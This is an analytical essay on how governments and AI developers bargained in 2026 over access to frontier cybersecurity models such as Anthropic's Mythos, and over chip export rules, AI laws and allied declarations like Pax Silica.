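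In mid-May Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their membership and share findings, tools and code at their own discretion, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). They could now share this material with regulators, the volunteers who maintain free software, and the press (Techzine's *Anthropic allows partners to share findings from Mythos*).

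Anthropic said that the partners had asked for confidentiality. That is plausible, since few companies want to publicize flaws in their products. Secrecy suited both sides of the contract but left outsiders worse off, much like the third country in the bargaining example. Those outsiders included European banks and governments, which ran software that Mythos had found flaws in. No European institution could see the findings.

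The new terms probably made outsiders safer, provided partners don't publish a flaw before a repair exists. Partners can still choose not to disclose flaws. Criticism explains the change better than competition does, because Gottheimer had complained about this term, while no rival programme is known to have offered partners a looser one.

### OpenAI's offer and ENISA's negotiation

The European Commission, the EU's executive, met Anthropic four or five times after the April announcement without getting access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. Euro-area finance ministers demanded access, and the European Central Bank called in banks to discuss the danger. In early May, Anthropic declined to appear before a European Parliament committee, citing short notice.

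George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, then wrote to the Commission in May offering access to a new model that could also find and exploit flaws. In *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, LaCasse describes competitors positioning themselves as alternatives to Anthropic. A Commission spokesman also warned that the Commission would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers under the AI Act began in August.

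At the end of May, Commission officials flew to San Francisco, and over the following weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) first reported the offer on 1 June. An ENISA spokesperson confirmed it but said the two sides were still working out the conditions.

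Both sides had conditions. The Europeans had to guarantee "secure access", according to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Anthropic had good reason to insist on this, because an intruder in ENISA's network could have used the model against ENISA's members. The Financial Times reported that the talks also covered how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. An agency that uses Mythos to check its code may have to send an American company both the code and a list of the agency's weaknesses. American authorities might be able to demand both under the CLOUD Act.

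Neither side has published the terms. The Next Web guessed that ENISA's right to pass findings to EU member states was another obstacle. If so, the 27 national agencies that had no access of their own would have lost out.

### The June widening

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries. Many ran power, water, health or communications systems. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic said that a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

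Anthropic has not published the list, but CPO Magazine names ENISA, NATO, South Korea's internet security agency KISA, the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Telecom, and the American login company Okta.

A government had little chance of winning places in the programme by offering Anthropic easier terms than its neighbours did. Anthropic chose partners by how much damage an attack could do, and the number of places was not fixed, since it planned to expand further. The new partners bore the cost of meeting the security requirements. The programme was therefore closer to the diffusion rule, under which a country could get more chips only by accepting more safeguards, than to a contest over who would offer the easiest terms.

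### The June block

A few days later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, went only to approved partners. As a new condition of using Fable, Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could detect and study misuse. This reduced customers' privacy, and Anthropic said the policy carried "real costs" for its business.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Officials believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor flaws,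 which other public models could also find.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but others also thought the order went too far. Within a week, more than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts had called on the government to lift it, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Anthropic's defence resembles the argument for looser drone exports, that buyers could get the same thing elsewhere, but this time the government did not accept it.

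Some early partners, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept access to Mythos Preview during the block, while ENISA had no access, according to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). American organisations also regained access first, when the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies on 26 June (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with extra safeguards. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations, all of them American according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

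In this case the government tightened a supplier condition rather than bidding it down, which hurt American customers, foreign customers and Anthropic. It also gave allies a reason to doubt that the supply was reliable. A hospital in Spain that had come to rely on Fable 5 to check its software lost access overnight because of a dispute that did not involve Spain.

### Washington's say over partners

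The White House also restricted Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI. In late June it asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Both OpenAI and the administration considered the model roughly equal to Mythos. OpenAI agreed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

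In June, President Trump signed an executive order promising a voluntary process in which developers would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order ruled out turning the process into a licensing regime. OpenAI executives said no such process existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, so companies were complying with requests that were not based on published rules.

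By July, allies saw the US government, rather than the companies, as the gatekeeper. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes European frustration before NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. European governments wanted access and were building AI for their own defence, but officials expected leaders to say little about the matter at the summit. NATO had reportedly joined Project Glasswing a month earlier, but its members complained that Washington could decide, from one week to the next, which of them got the models.

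On 17 July CNBC reported that new partners in Project Glasswing and in Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, needed government approval. Its two sources contradicted the White House, which called participation voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). A White House official said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" (Benzinga, *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic's Most Powerful*). Both accounts could be accurate in a narrow sense, because a company that had lost its best models for more than two weeks in June would hesitate to refuse a request in July.

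### ENISA gets the older model

ENISA got access in September. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that the agency was testing Mythos 5, for defensive use only. The confirmation came more than three months after the offer and five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model.

Anthropic had meanwhile released a stronger version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, but ENISA did not get it, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). ENISA did get OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, The Next Web reports in *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The agency had earlier received another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*).

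The AI Act may have helped, because from 2 August the Commission could demand access to the most powerful models, whereas in May it could only ask. The Commission credited "constructive" work with Anthropic and did not say whether its new powers had made a difference. The powers may have mattered without being used, because a company that expects an order in August has less to lose by agreeing to an earlier request.

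The EU also set out to meet the supplier's demand for security. The Commission and ENISA were preparing a plan for structured access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. European taxpayers will pay for the platform, but it should make the next negotiation easier, since a developer would examine one protected site instead of dozens of agencies.

### American testers before British ones

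AISI was among the first organisations outside the United States to test a Mythos model. In September, however, Anthropic released the newest one, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had released a new model without doing so (Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Anthropic said that only American organisations had the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The decision prompted fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

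On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says this request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. But the order of events is unclear, because AISI tested OpenAI's Astra in early September, after Mythos 5.1 had been released without an AISI test. Either the White House had treated the two companies differently, or it made a general request only later.

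The harm fell first on AISI, which could not look for dangers before release. It also fell on countries that rely on AISI's findings because they have no comparable institute. American agencies could test the same models, but allies would have to trust them to share what they found. Anthropic and OpenAI also lost a skilled outside tester.

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so Britain lobbied instead, led by its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Mythos 5.1 had been in use for 40 days by then.

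There is no public sign that Britain gave up any of its own rules to get the tests back, though it may have made private promises. It was publicly calling for more regulation while it sought access. The day after the reversal, Narayan was due to give a speech warning that AI developers could not be left to regulate themselves, and to announce stricter reporting of AI-related security breaches. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had also promised to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue common safety standards, which Trump opposes.

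### Where the terms stood in December 2026

AISI had regained early access but still had no legal right to it. The latest version ENISA was confirmed to have was Mythos 5. American organisations had received Mythos 5.1 first, and Anthropic needed the US government's cooperation to extend access abroad. The table traces each condition to its last publicly known status.

| Condition | Who set it | Who bore most of the cost | Last known position |
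|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive use only | Anthropic | Organisations left out of the programme | In force, including for ENISA |
| Secrecy about findings | Anthropic, at its partners' request | Other users of the same software | Loosened in May |
| Security checks before access | Anthropic | New partners | In force |
| Limits on Anthropic's access to EU systems | The EU, in negotiation | Unknown | Secret |
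| No use by foreign nationals | US government | All customers, and Anthropic | Lifted on 30 June |
| Government approval of new partners | US government, reportedly | Allied organisations | Disputed by the White House |
| American tests before British ones | US government | AISI and countries that use its findings | Reversed by 11 October |

### Scarcity, rival recipients and a rival supplier

Anthropic kept its conditions strict for everyone it admitted, as we would expect when access is scarce. But it would have had good reason to insist on defensive use even with a single applicant, because one careless user could do great harm. In June it sold Fable 5, a version of the same model, to the public, relying on built-in safeguards and monitoring. This is partial evidence that Anthropic wasn't rationing Mythos to drive a hard bargain. If it had been, it would have had little reason to sell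 Fable 5.

The release of Fable 5, however, raises the question of whether competition between suppliers led Anthropic to lower its standard for safeguards. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level cybersecurity abilities. Fable 5 was on sale within ten days. One explanation that doesn't involve competition is that Fable's safeguards were meant to block those abilities, not to make them safe to offer, and testers had worked on them for weeks. Anthropic also expected rivals to catch up soon, which could have made a quick release more attractive. Nothing public shows that it lowered its standard for this reason.

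There is no evidence that any allied recipient offered to drop a condition to get ahead of another. The EU argued for months about Anthropic's access to its systems instead of accepting the first terms offered. About 100 days passed between the offer to ENISA and the confirmation of access, but not all of that delay shows EU firmness. The American block accounted for 18 of those days, and Mythos 5 then remained limited to approved American organisations for an unknown part of the summer. The final terms are secret, so it is unclear whether the EU kept, softened or abandoned its limits. By September the Commission had also agreed to cut back parts of the AI Act, but its stated reason was competitiveness.

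AISI's pre-release testing is the only recipient condition that clearly weakened, and the supplier's government weakened it. An agreement among Britain, the EU and Japan never to accept an untested model would not have prevented the White House from making its request. But the White House might have had more to lose by making it if the allies had been willing to refuse a model tested only by American agencies.

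The effect of OpenAI's offer is harder to judge. Anthropic gave way to the EU about three weeks later, which is consistent with fear of losing a customer. But by then Anthropic was also under pressure from finance ministers, the Parliament, the coming enforcement powers and a delegation in its own city. It was about to admit 150 organisations in any case, and ENISA was only one of them. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the Parliament that companies were already successfully using less sophisticated models to find and repair flaws, so the EU may have needed Mythos less urgently than its politicians suggested.

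The later record suggests that the offer affected whether the EU got access more than it affected the terms. If Anthropic had been competing hard for ENISA, it would probably have matched OpenAI's speed. But ENISA got Astra in about a week, and by the time it received Mythos 5, there was already a newer version it could not get. It is also not known whether OpenAI asked for fewer safeguards than Anthropic did, because neither company's terms are public.

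Anthropic and OpenAI also answer to the same government, so OpenAI could not offer Europe a model that the White House had asked it to hold back. By contrast, Huawei could offer a Gulf customer chips without asking Washington, and Russia could offer Saudi Arabia a reactor. Chinese models are the alternative that Washington does not control. According to the German Marshall Fund, the best of them reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. They could therefore put pressure on the terms for Fable before those for Mythos.

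## Allies' own technology rules as a bargaining concession

Governments that want American chips and models also write rules that American companies dislike, and trade negotiators can discuss both together. In the second half of 2025, the European Union, Britain and South Korea each agreed terms with Washington on technology or digital rules, alongside tariffs and investment. Whether any of them weakened a recipient condition depends on which rules they gave up. If Britain dropped its tax on search engines, it would lose revenue but not protection from dangerous AI models. Dropping model testing or the safety duties in an AI law would matter much more. Rules on online content fall somewhere in between, because they protect people from harm but apply mainly to social media.

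On 25 August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. BIS has not obviously acted on the threat. When it imposed new licence requirements on five countries in November 2026, it cited diversion, and the five did not include Britain or France, which both tax digital services.

### What the EU promised in August 2025

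Four days before that threat, the United States and the EU had published the terms of a trade deal reached in July in Turnberry, Scotland. The German Marshall Fund pointed out that the deal was not legally binding. Under the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), the EU "intends to purchase" at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It also plans to adopt technology security requirements "in line with those of the United States" to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". Once those requirements were in place, the United States would try to make chip exports easier.

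The EU was promising to tighten a supplier condition by adopting American-style security rules. It is less clear what the EU got in return, because most of its members could already import chips without a licence. The promise was probably most useful as insurance, since BIS then planned to replace the diffusion rule and an EU with such security rules could expect better treatment under the replacement. The $40 billion chip commitment was also soft, because private companies buy most of Europe's chips and the EU can't order them to buy.

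A separate point covers digital regulation and does not link it to chips. Both sides committed to addressing "unjustified digital trade barriers" but did not define them. The EU's one specific concession was to rule out network usage fees, which telecoms operators would like to charge companies such as Netflix for the traffic they generate. Both sides also agreed not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions. Network fees determine who pays for cables, so the EU did not weaken any safety protections by ruling them out.

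The statement does not mention the AI Act, digital taxes, or the EU's two main laws on large platforms, the Digital Services Act (on content) and the Digital Markets Act (on competition). The negotiators did name other European laws that Washington wanted changed. The Commission promised to propose changes to a law that makes large companies answerable for abuses in their supply chains, and to look for more flexibility in its carbon border charge. If the United States had won a concession on the AI Act, the negotiators would probably have named it too. But the vague wording on barriers leaves American officials free to raise the AI Act later.

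The EU kept enforcing its rules on large platforms afterwards. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its position in online advertising, and in December it fined Elon Musk's X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. According to Stan (2026), in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*, it was still unclear whether the platform laws would survive American pressure when the European Parliament passed the trade deal in June 2026 by 440 votes to 151.

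The EU was even moving toward a tax on digital services despite a US tariff threat. In June 2026 Trump threatened 100% tariffs on countries that impose such taxes (BNN Bloomberg, *Trump threatens 100% tariff penalty on countries that impose tax on digital services*, 2026). Five months later, the draft EU budget plan for 2028–34 included a 3% digital services tax (Stanciuc, *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax*, 2026). The US State Department and Ireland, an EU member state, both rejected any such tax (Kitson, *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*, 2026), and the EU's proposal may never pass.

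### The digital omnibus

The EU did loosen the AI Act through a separate law. In November 2025, three months after the joint statement, the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. The part on AI became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

| Duty under the AI Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
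|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
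| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Act classes systems as "high-risk" when their mistakes could badly hurt someone, as with software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Their developers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The delay weakens this safeguard, so a bank customer whom a biased system turns down in early 2027 will not have the protection that the original timetable promised. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the marking delay was much smaller, and that systems that came onto the market from August 2026 had to comply at once.

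European institutions blamed the delay on missing technical standards. The Act sets out requirements in general terms, and companies need standards to know, for example, what counts as adequate record-keeping. Danish Standards, one of the bodies that write standards, gives their absence as a reason for the postponement in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that businesses had also been worried about the August 2026 date because the standards and guidelines were not ready. Domestic lobbying and late standards would be enough to cause such a delay without pressure from Washington.

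American pressure remains a possible contributing cause, since the proposal came soon after the trade deal and American companies sell many high-risk systems. But the changes don't fit that explanation well. The EU left in place the duties for general-purpose models, which are the ones that fall most heavily on American frontier developers. It also gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If the EU had been weakening its AI law in exchange for chips, it would more likely have cut the duties that the American government cared about.

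Rivalry with other allies is harder to rule out, because the Commission's wider justification, "competitiveness", partly reflects a worry that companies will move somewhere with lighter rules. This resembles competition over tax and labour standards, in which countries compete for investment rather than for chips or models. No official has said on record that the EU had to match a concession by Britain, Japan or South Korea.

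### South Korea

South Korea made broader promises about its digital rules than the EU did. In a joint statement with the US in November 2025, it promised that its digital laws, including those on network usage fees and online platforms, would not discriminate against American companies or create unnecessary barriers for them. It also agreed to make it easier to move data abroad, including location data. In return it got a 15% tariff, which for cars was a cut from 25%. In the same statement, the US accepted South Korean uranium enrichment.

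Most of this concerns competition and market access. A promise not to discriminate would still let South Korea regulate Google if it treated its own search company, Naver, the same way, so the promise is less restrictive than the EU's outright rejection of network fees. Location data is the exception because it involved security. For almost two decades the government had refused to let Google export detailed map data, partly because North Korea could use it to find military sites. In February 2026 it approved the export on condition that Google hide sensitive places. This was the closest South Korea came to trading a protective rule for better trade terms, and it kept part of the protection.

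South Korea's main AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. Companies have to tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, and developers of "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care and lending have to manage risks and provide for human oversight. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, must also assess and reduce safety risks. Large foreign companies without a Korean office have to appoint a local representative, so the law reaches American developers.

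The maximum fine under South Korea's AI law is 30 million won, about $20,000, which a frontier developer would hardly notice, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. Neither American pressure under Trump nor competition with Japan's AI law can explain the low maximum. The National Assembly passed the law, with that maximum, in December 2024, before Trump returned to office and five months before Japan, an obvious rival for AI investment, passed its own law, which has no fines.

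The grace period is more ambiguous because the government settled on it during the trade talks. Its stated purpose was to give companies time to adapt. Korean start-ups had complained that they were not ready, and they benefit from the delay at least as much as American companies do. It could end in January 2027. If the government extends it only for foreign developers, domestic lobbying would no longer be a good explanation.

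### Britain's technology deal

Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI announced £31 billion of investment alongside it.

In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the British and American governments said they intended to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", a phrase that British ministers had used for their own light regulation since 2023. They also planned closer work between AISI and its American counterpart, including on "understanding of the most advanced model capabilities". The memorandum created no legal obligations, and national law still applied. On paper, Britain gave up no safeguard and gained some support for its testers.

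The memorandum did, however, say that the technology deal would take effect only "alongside substantive progress" on the tariff agreement that the two countries had reached in May 2025. In December the United States suspended the technology deal. The Americans objected to Britain's tax on digital services, its regulation of online safety and its food standards, according to a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today, *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025). None of the reported complaints concerned AI testing or AI law.

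British ministers insisted that they would not negotiate away digital regulation or the digital tax, which the chancellor had just kept. The tax takes 2% of the British revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces and raises about £800 million a year. An official told City AM that the Americans were "hardball negotiating" but that Britain would "stand our ground" (*US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*).

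Britain has mostly done so, though less firmly as the threats grew. Talks restarted in February 2026, but by late October the deal had been only partly restored, with tax and online safety still unresolved, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). Companies had by then abandoned some of their promised investment. In August, after Trump threatened a 100% tariff, Andy Burnham's new government signalled that it might reconsider the digital services tax, according to *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026). Kirkwood notes that Politico reported Britain would keep the tax until there was a global replacement.

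Britain tightened its content rules while the talks continued. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October 2026 that it had banned using AI to create intimate images of people without their consent and had announced a social media ban for under-16s. So Washington's open pressure was mainly over a tax and food standards, where a concession would not have made AI less safe, and over online safety rules, which Britain had not weakened.

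The signed partnership on testing did little to protect AISI. AISI tested frontier models while the deal was suspended or only partly revived, and it temporarily lost early access a year after the signing.

### The AI bill that Britain never passed

The more important British rule is one that Labour promised but has not enacted. Before the 2024 election Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, said the party would legally require AI companies to share test results. Its manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the new government repeated the aim that July in the King's Speech, which lists planned laws (Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*). Such a law would have made AISI's voluntary testing a legally binding recipient condition.

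UK ministers repeatedly delayed their AI bill. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that they had done so partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. The King's Speech of May 2026 omitted the bill (Jones 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). The government instead planned a law on regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules (Osborne Clarke, *Regulatory Outlook*). Domestic politics explains much of this. Keir Starmer's government was counting on American investment in data centres for growth, and an unresolved dispute over AI and copyright made any bill harder to write.

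Burnham's government, which took over that summer, sent mixed signals. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes ministers struggling to agree how far the rules should go. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised that "we will legislate wherever necessary" but added that no country could meet these challenges alone.

On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the BBC a plainer reason for not legislating. He said the difficulty with a law would be if Britain "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. He also said that testing before release should not become a legal duty and that no single country could pass such a law. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin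 (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

Reynolds gave fear of losing access as a reason to go without a safeguard more openly than any other official in these three cases. This isn't quite bidding down, though. He did not say that France or Japan had offered developers easier terms, and Britain gave up a stronger condition it had promised but never enacted, rather than repealing an existing one. His explanation also came more than two years after the promise, when the bill had already stalled for other reasons. Fear of losing access may be keeping the bill off the agenda now, but it probably played a smaller part in the early delays.

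His argument has some force. Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, so a developer that disliked a British law could leave with little loss, or release its models there months late. A developer that objected to a new regulator could also stop giving AISI its models.

Britain had no binding law for frontier AI developers in September 2026, but AISI lost its early access anyway. The EU does have binding duties for these developers, and ENISA still got models from Anthropic and OpenAI that month. These are only two cases, and the EU's larger market may explain the difference.

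Labour MP Liam Byrne disagreed with Reynolds and argued that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. As with California's exhaust limits, Parliament's power to do so depends on how much companies want to sell in Britain, which favours Reynolds's view while computing power is scarce. However, Reynolds's objection is to Britain acting alone, and a week earlier Burnham had called on nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

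## Attempts at a common floor among allies

Three weeks before Reynolds said that no single country could pass a law on frontier models, Britain had joined nine other countries in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The US State Department called the result a "common baseline", but the declaration was not binding, so governments bargaining one by one still lacked a binding minimum. On the day of the signing, the US also announced stricter chip rules that covered Singapore, one of the signatories.

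### Pax Silica and its two declarations

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to bring together countries that supply the minerals, machines, energy, chips and data centres behind AI. Seven countries signed its founding declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank.

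The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page long. Its signatories "encourage" partnerships, "seek" trusted networks and "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. On safeguards, they recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" for protecting sensitive technology. Each country therefore keeps its existing rules, and a country without a ban on reselling chips does not have to adopt one. The declaration has no clauses on inspections, reports or penalties.

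On 15 November 2026 ten members, the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. This declaration is more specific about what needs protection, as Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports. It covers sensitive technologies, meaning goods, software, materials and know-how whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile party a military advantage or economic leverage. It also covers critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. An Nvidia server passing through Singapore would count as a sensitive technology, and the port as critical infrastructure.

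The ten governments called for stronger enforcement of their national policies and proposed five working groups on pro-innovation policies, the adoption of AI in major industries, supply chain cooperation, secure hubs for trade and industry, and the security and resilience of AI. The American documents say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order. The security group is the natural place to write safeguard conditions, though governments could use the innovation group to argue against them.

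The declaration creates no treaty-like legal obligations, and any specific measure will depend on later decisions by the members, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). If a data centre in Qatar let a barred company use its chips, the nine other governments could complain but would have no legal claim against Qatar.

One American project might eventually supply some verification. The State Department wants to build a "Silicon Highway", beginning in Panama, that would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to assess their risk from manifests and customs declarations, and speed trusted cargo through. In August 2026 it invited bids for up to $50 million, although the public listing showed total funding of $0. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had received the money or started work (*Ten Nations Agree to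 Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The system might catch servers that a smuggler had mislabelled, but it would not detect a Chinese company renting chips that had arrived lawfully.

### Who did not sign

The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21 members as of June 2026. Eleven of them did not sign in San Francisco: Argentina, Costa Rica, the European Union, Finland, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines and Sweden. They may not have been asked, since the State Department called the meeting a "Founders Retreat". The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) shows that the EU had accepted the founding text only five months earlier.

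The absences of the Netherlands and Taiwan matter most. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that advanced chip factories depend on. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, had only guest status when the group began, according to *Pax Silica*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank. American export law already reaches chips from Taiwanese factories, so Taiwan's absence matters less than it would in an agreement that relied on its signatories alone.

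Of the five countries that needed new licences from 19 November, only Singapore had signed.

### The rules that followed

BIS dated its press release on the new rule 15 November and filed the text for public inspection the next day. The main provisions require licences for data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese companies and for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. They show how far one supplier country can go without other countries' agreement.

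A data centre that was already serving such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face "future export restrictions". The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", software that chooses which products or posts to show people. A Malaysian operator that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese online retailer would need a licence if the retailer trains a general AI model on them, but not if it only uses them to recommend products. The operator might find it hard to tell which the retailer is doing.

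Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold of about 760 H100s applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work as a unit. On that reading, Chinese companies could rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres, 7,000 in all, without any of them needing a licence. Training a large model requires chips that work closely together, so the gap would be more useful for running finished models than for training new ones.

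BIS also threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new chip licences or a worse status in the export control system. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS will decide applications for countries already on the list case by case, weighing the quality of each country's own export controls and its cooperation with BIS on enforcement, according to webindia123's *US tightens export controls on advanced AI chips* (2026).

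Signing in San Francisco made no visible difference to the treatment of a country's companies:

| Country | Signed in San Francisco | Licence needed for a locally owned company to buy top AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | No |
| Germany | No | No |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysia | No | Yes |
| Qatar | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes, unless BIS has listed the company |

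One reason may be that different parts of the government handled the declaration and the chip rule. The State Department ran the declaration, while BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Singapore has less reason to rely on one department's promise if another can override it on the same day.

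### The Nvidia affair

The rule came out during a scandal at Nvidia. The company's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive involved in diverting chips to China in breach of American export controls, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Arab News, 2026). The scrutiny does not establish that Huang broke the law. A report four days later still called him chief executive, which may be an error or may mean he had not yet left.

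The affair probably affected the timing. Morrison Foerster describes the rule as arriving amid worldwide attention to chip diversion and predictions of intense oversight by Congress, which the Democrats had just won. But BIS did not mention Nvidia in its press release. It said the reason was remote computing, a loophole that American officials had known about for years.

Diplomacy may also have played a part. The declaration and the rule came just before President Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin on 19 November, a meeting that Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) mentions alongside the scandal. A president about to bargain with China might want tougher controls, if only to have something to trade, though nobody in the administration is on record as saying so.

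This time the supplier changed its mind in favour of more safeguards, and no rival offer was involved. No supplier or recipient was bidding for stricter terms, and the five countries had not asked for them.

### Chips for Chinese companies

On the day the rule took effect, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released confidential records of chip sales to China. Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026) summarises them. Over six months from December 2025, American companies applied to sell over 3.4 million chips to buyers in China, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD. BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter. The Pentagon believed some of the approved buyers had links to the Chinese military.

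The approvals dated from earlier in the year and only became public that week, so they don't show BIS loosening its terms for China while tightening them for Singapore. Approval also doesn't mean the chips were delivered. Even so, the number approved is larger than the 500,000 chips a year that Washington had planned for the Emirates, and recipients could fairly ask why a Malaysian data centre needs a licence to rent 800 chips to a Chinese company when BIS had allowed Chinese companies to buy hundreds of thousands.

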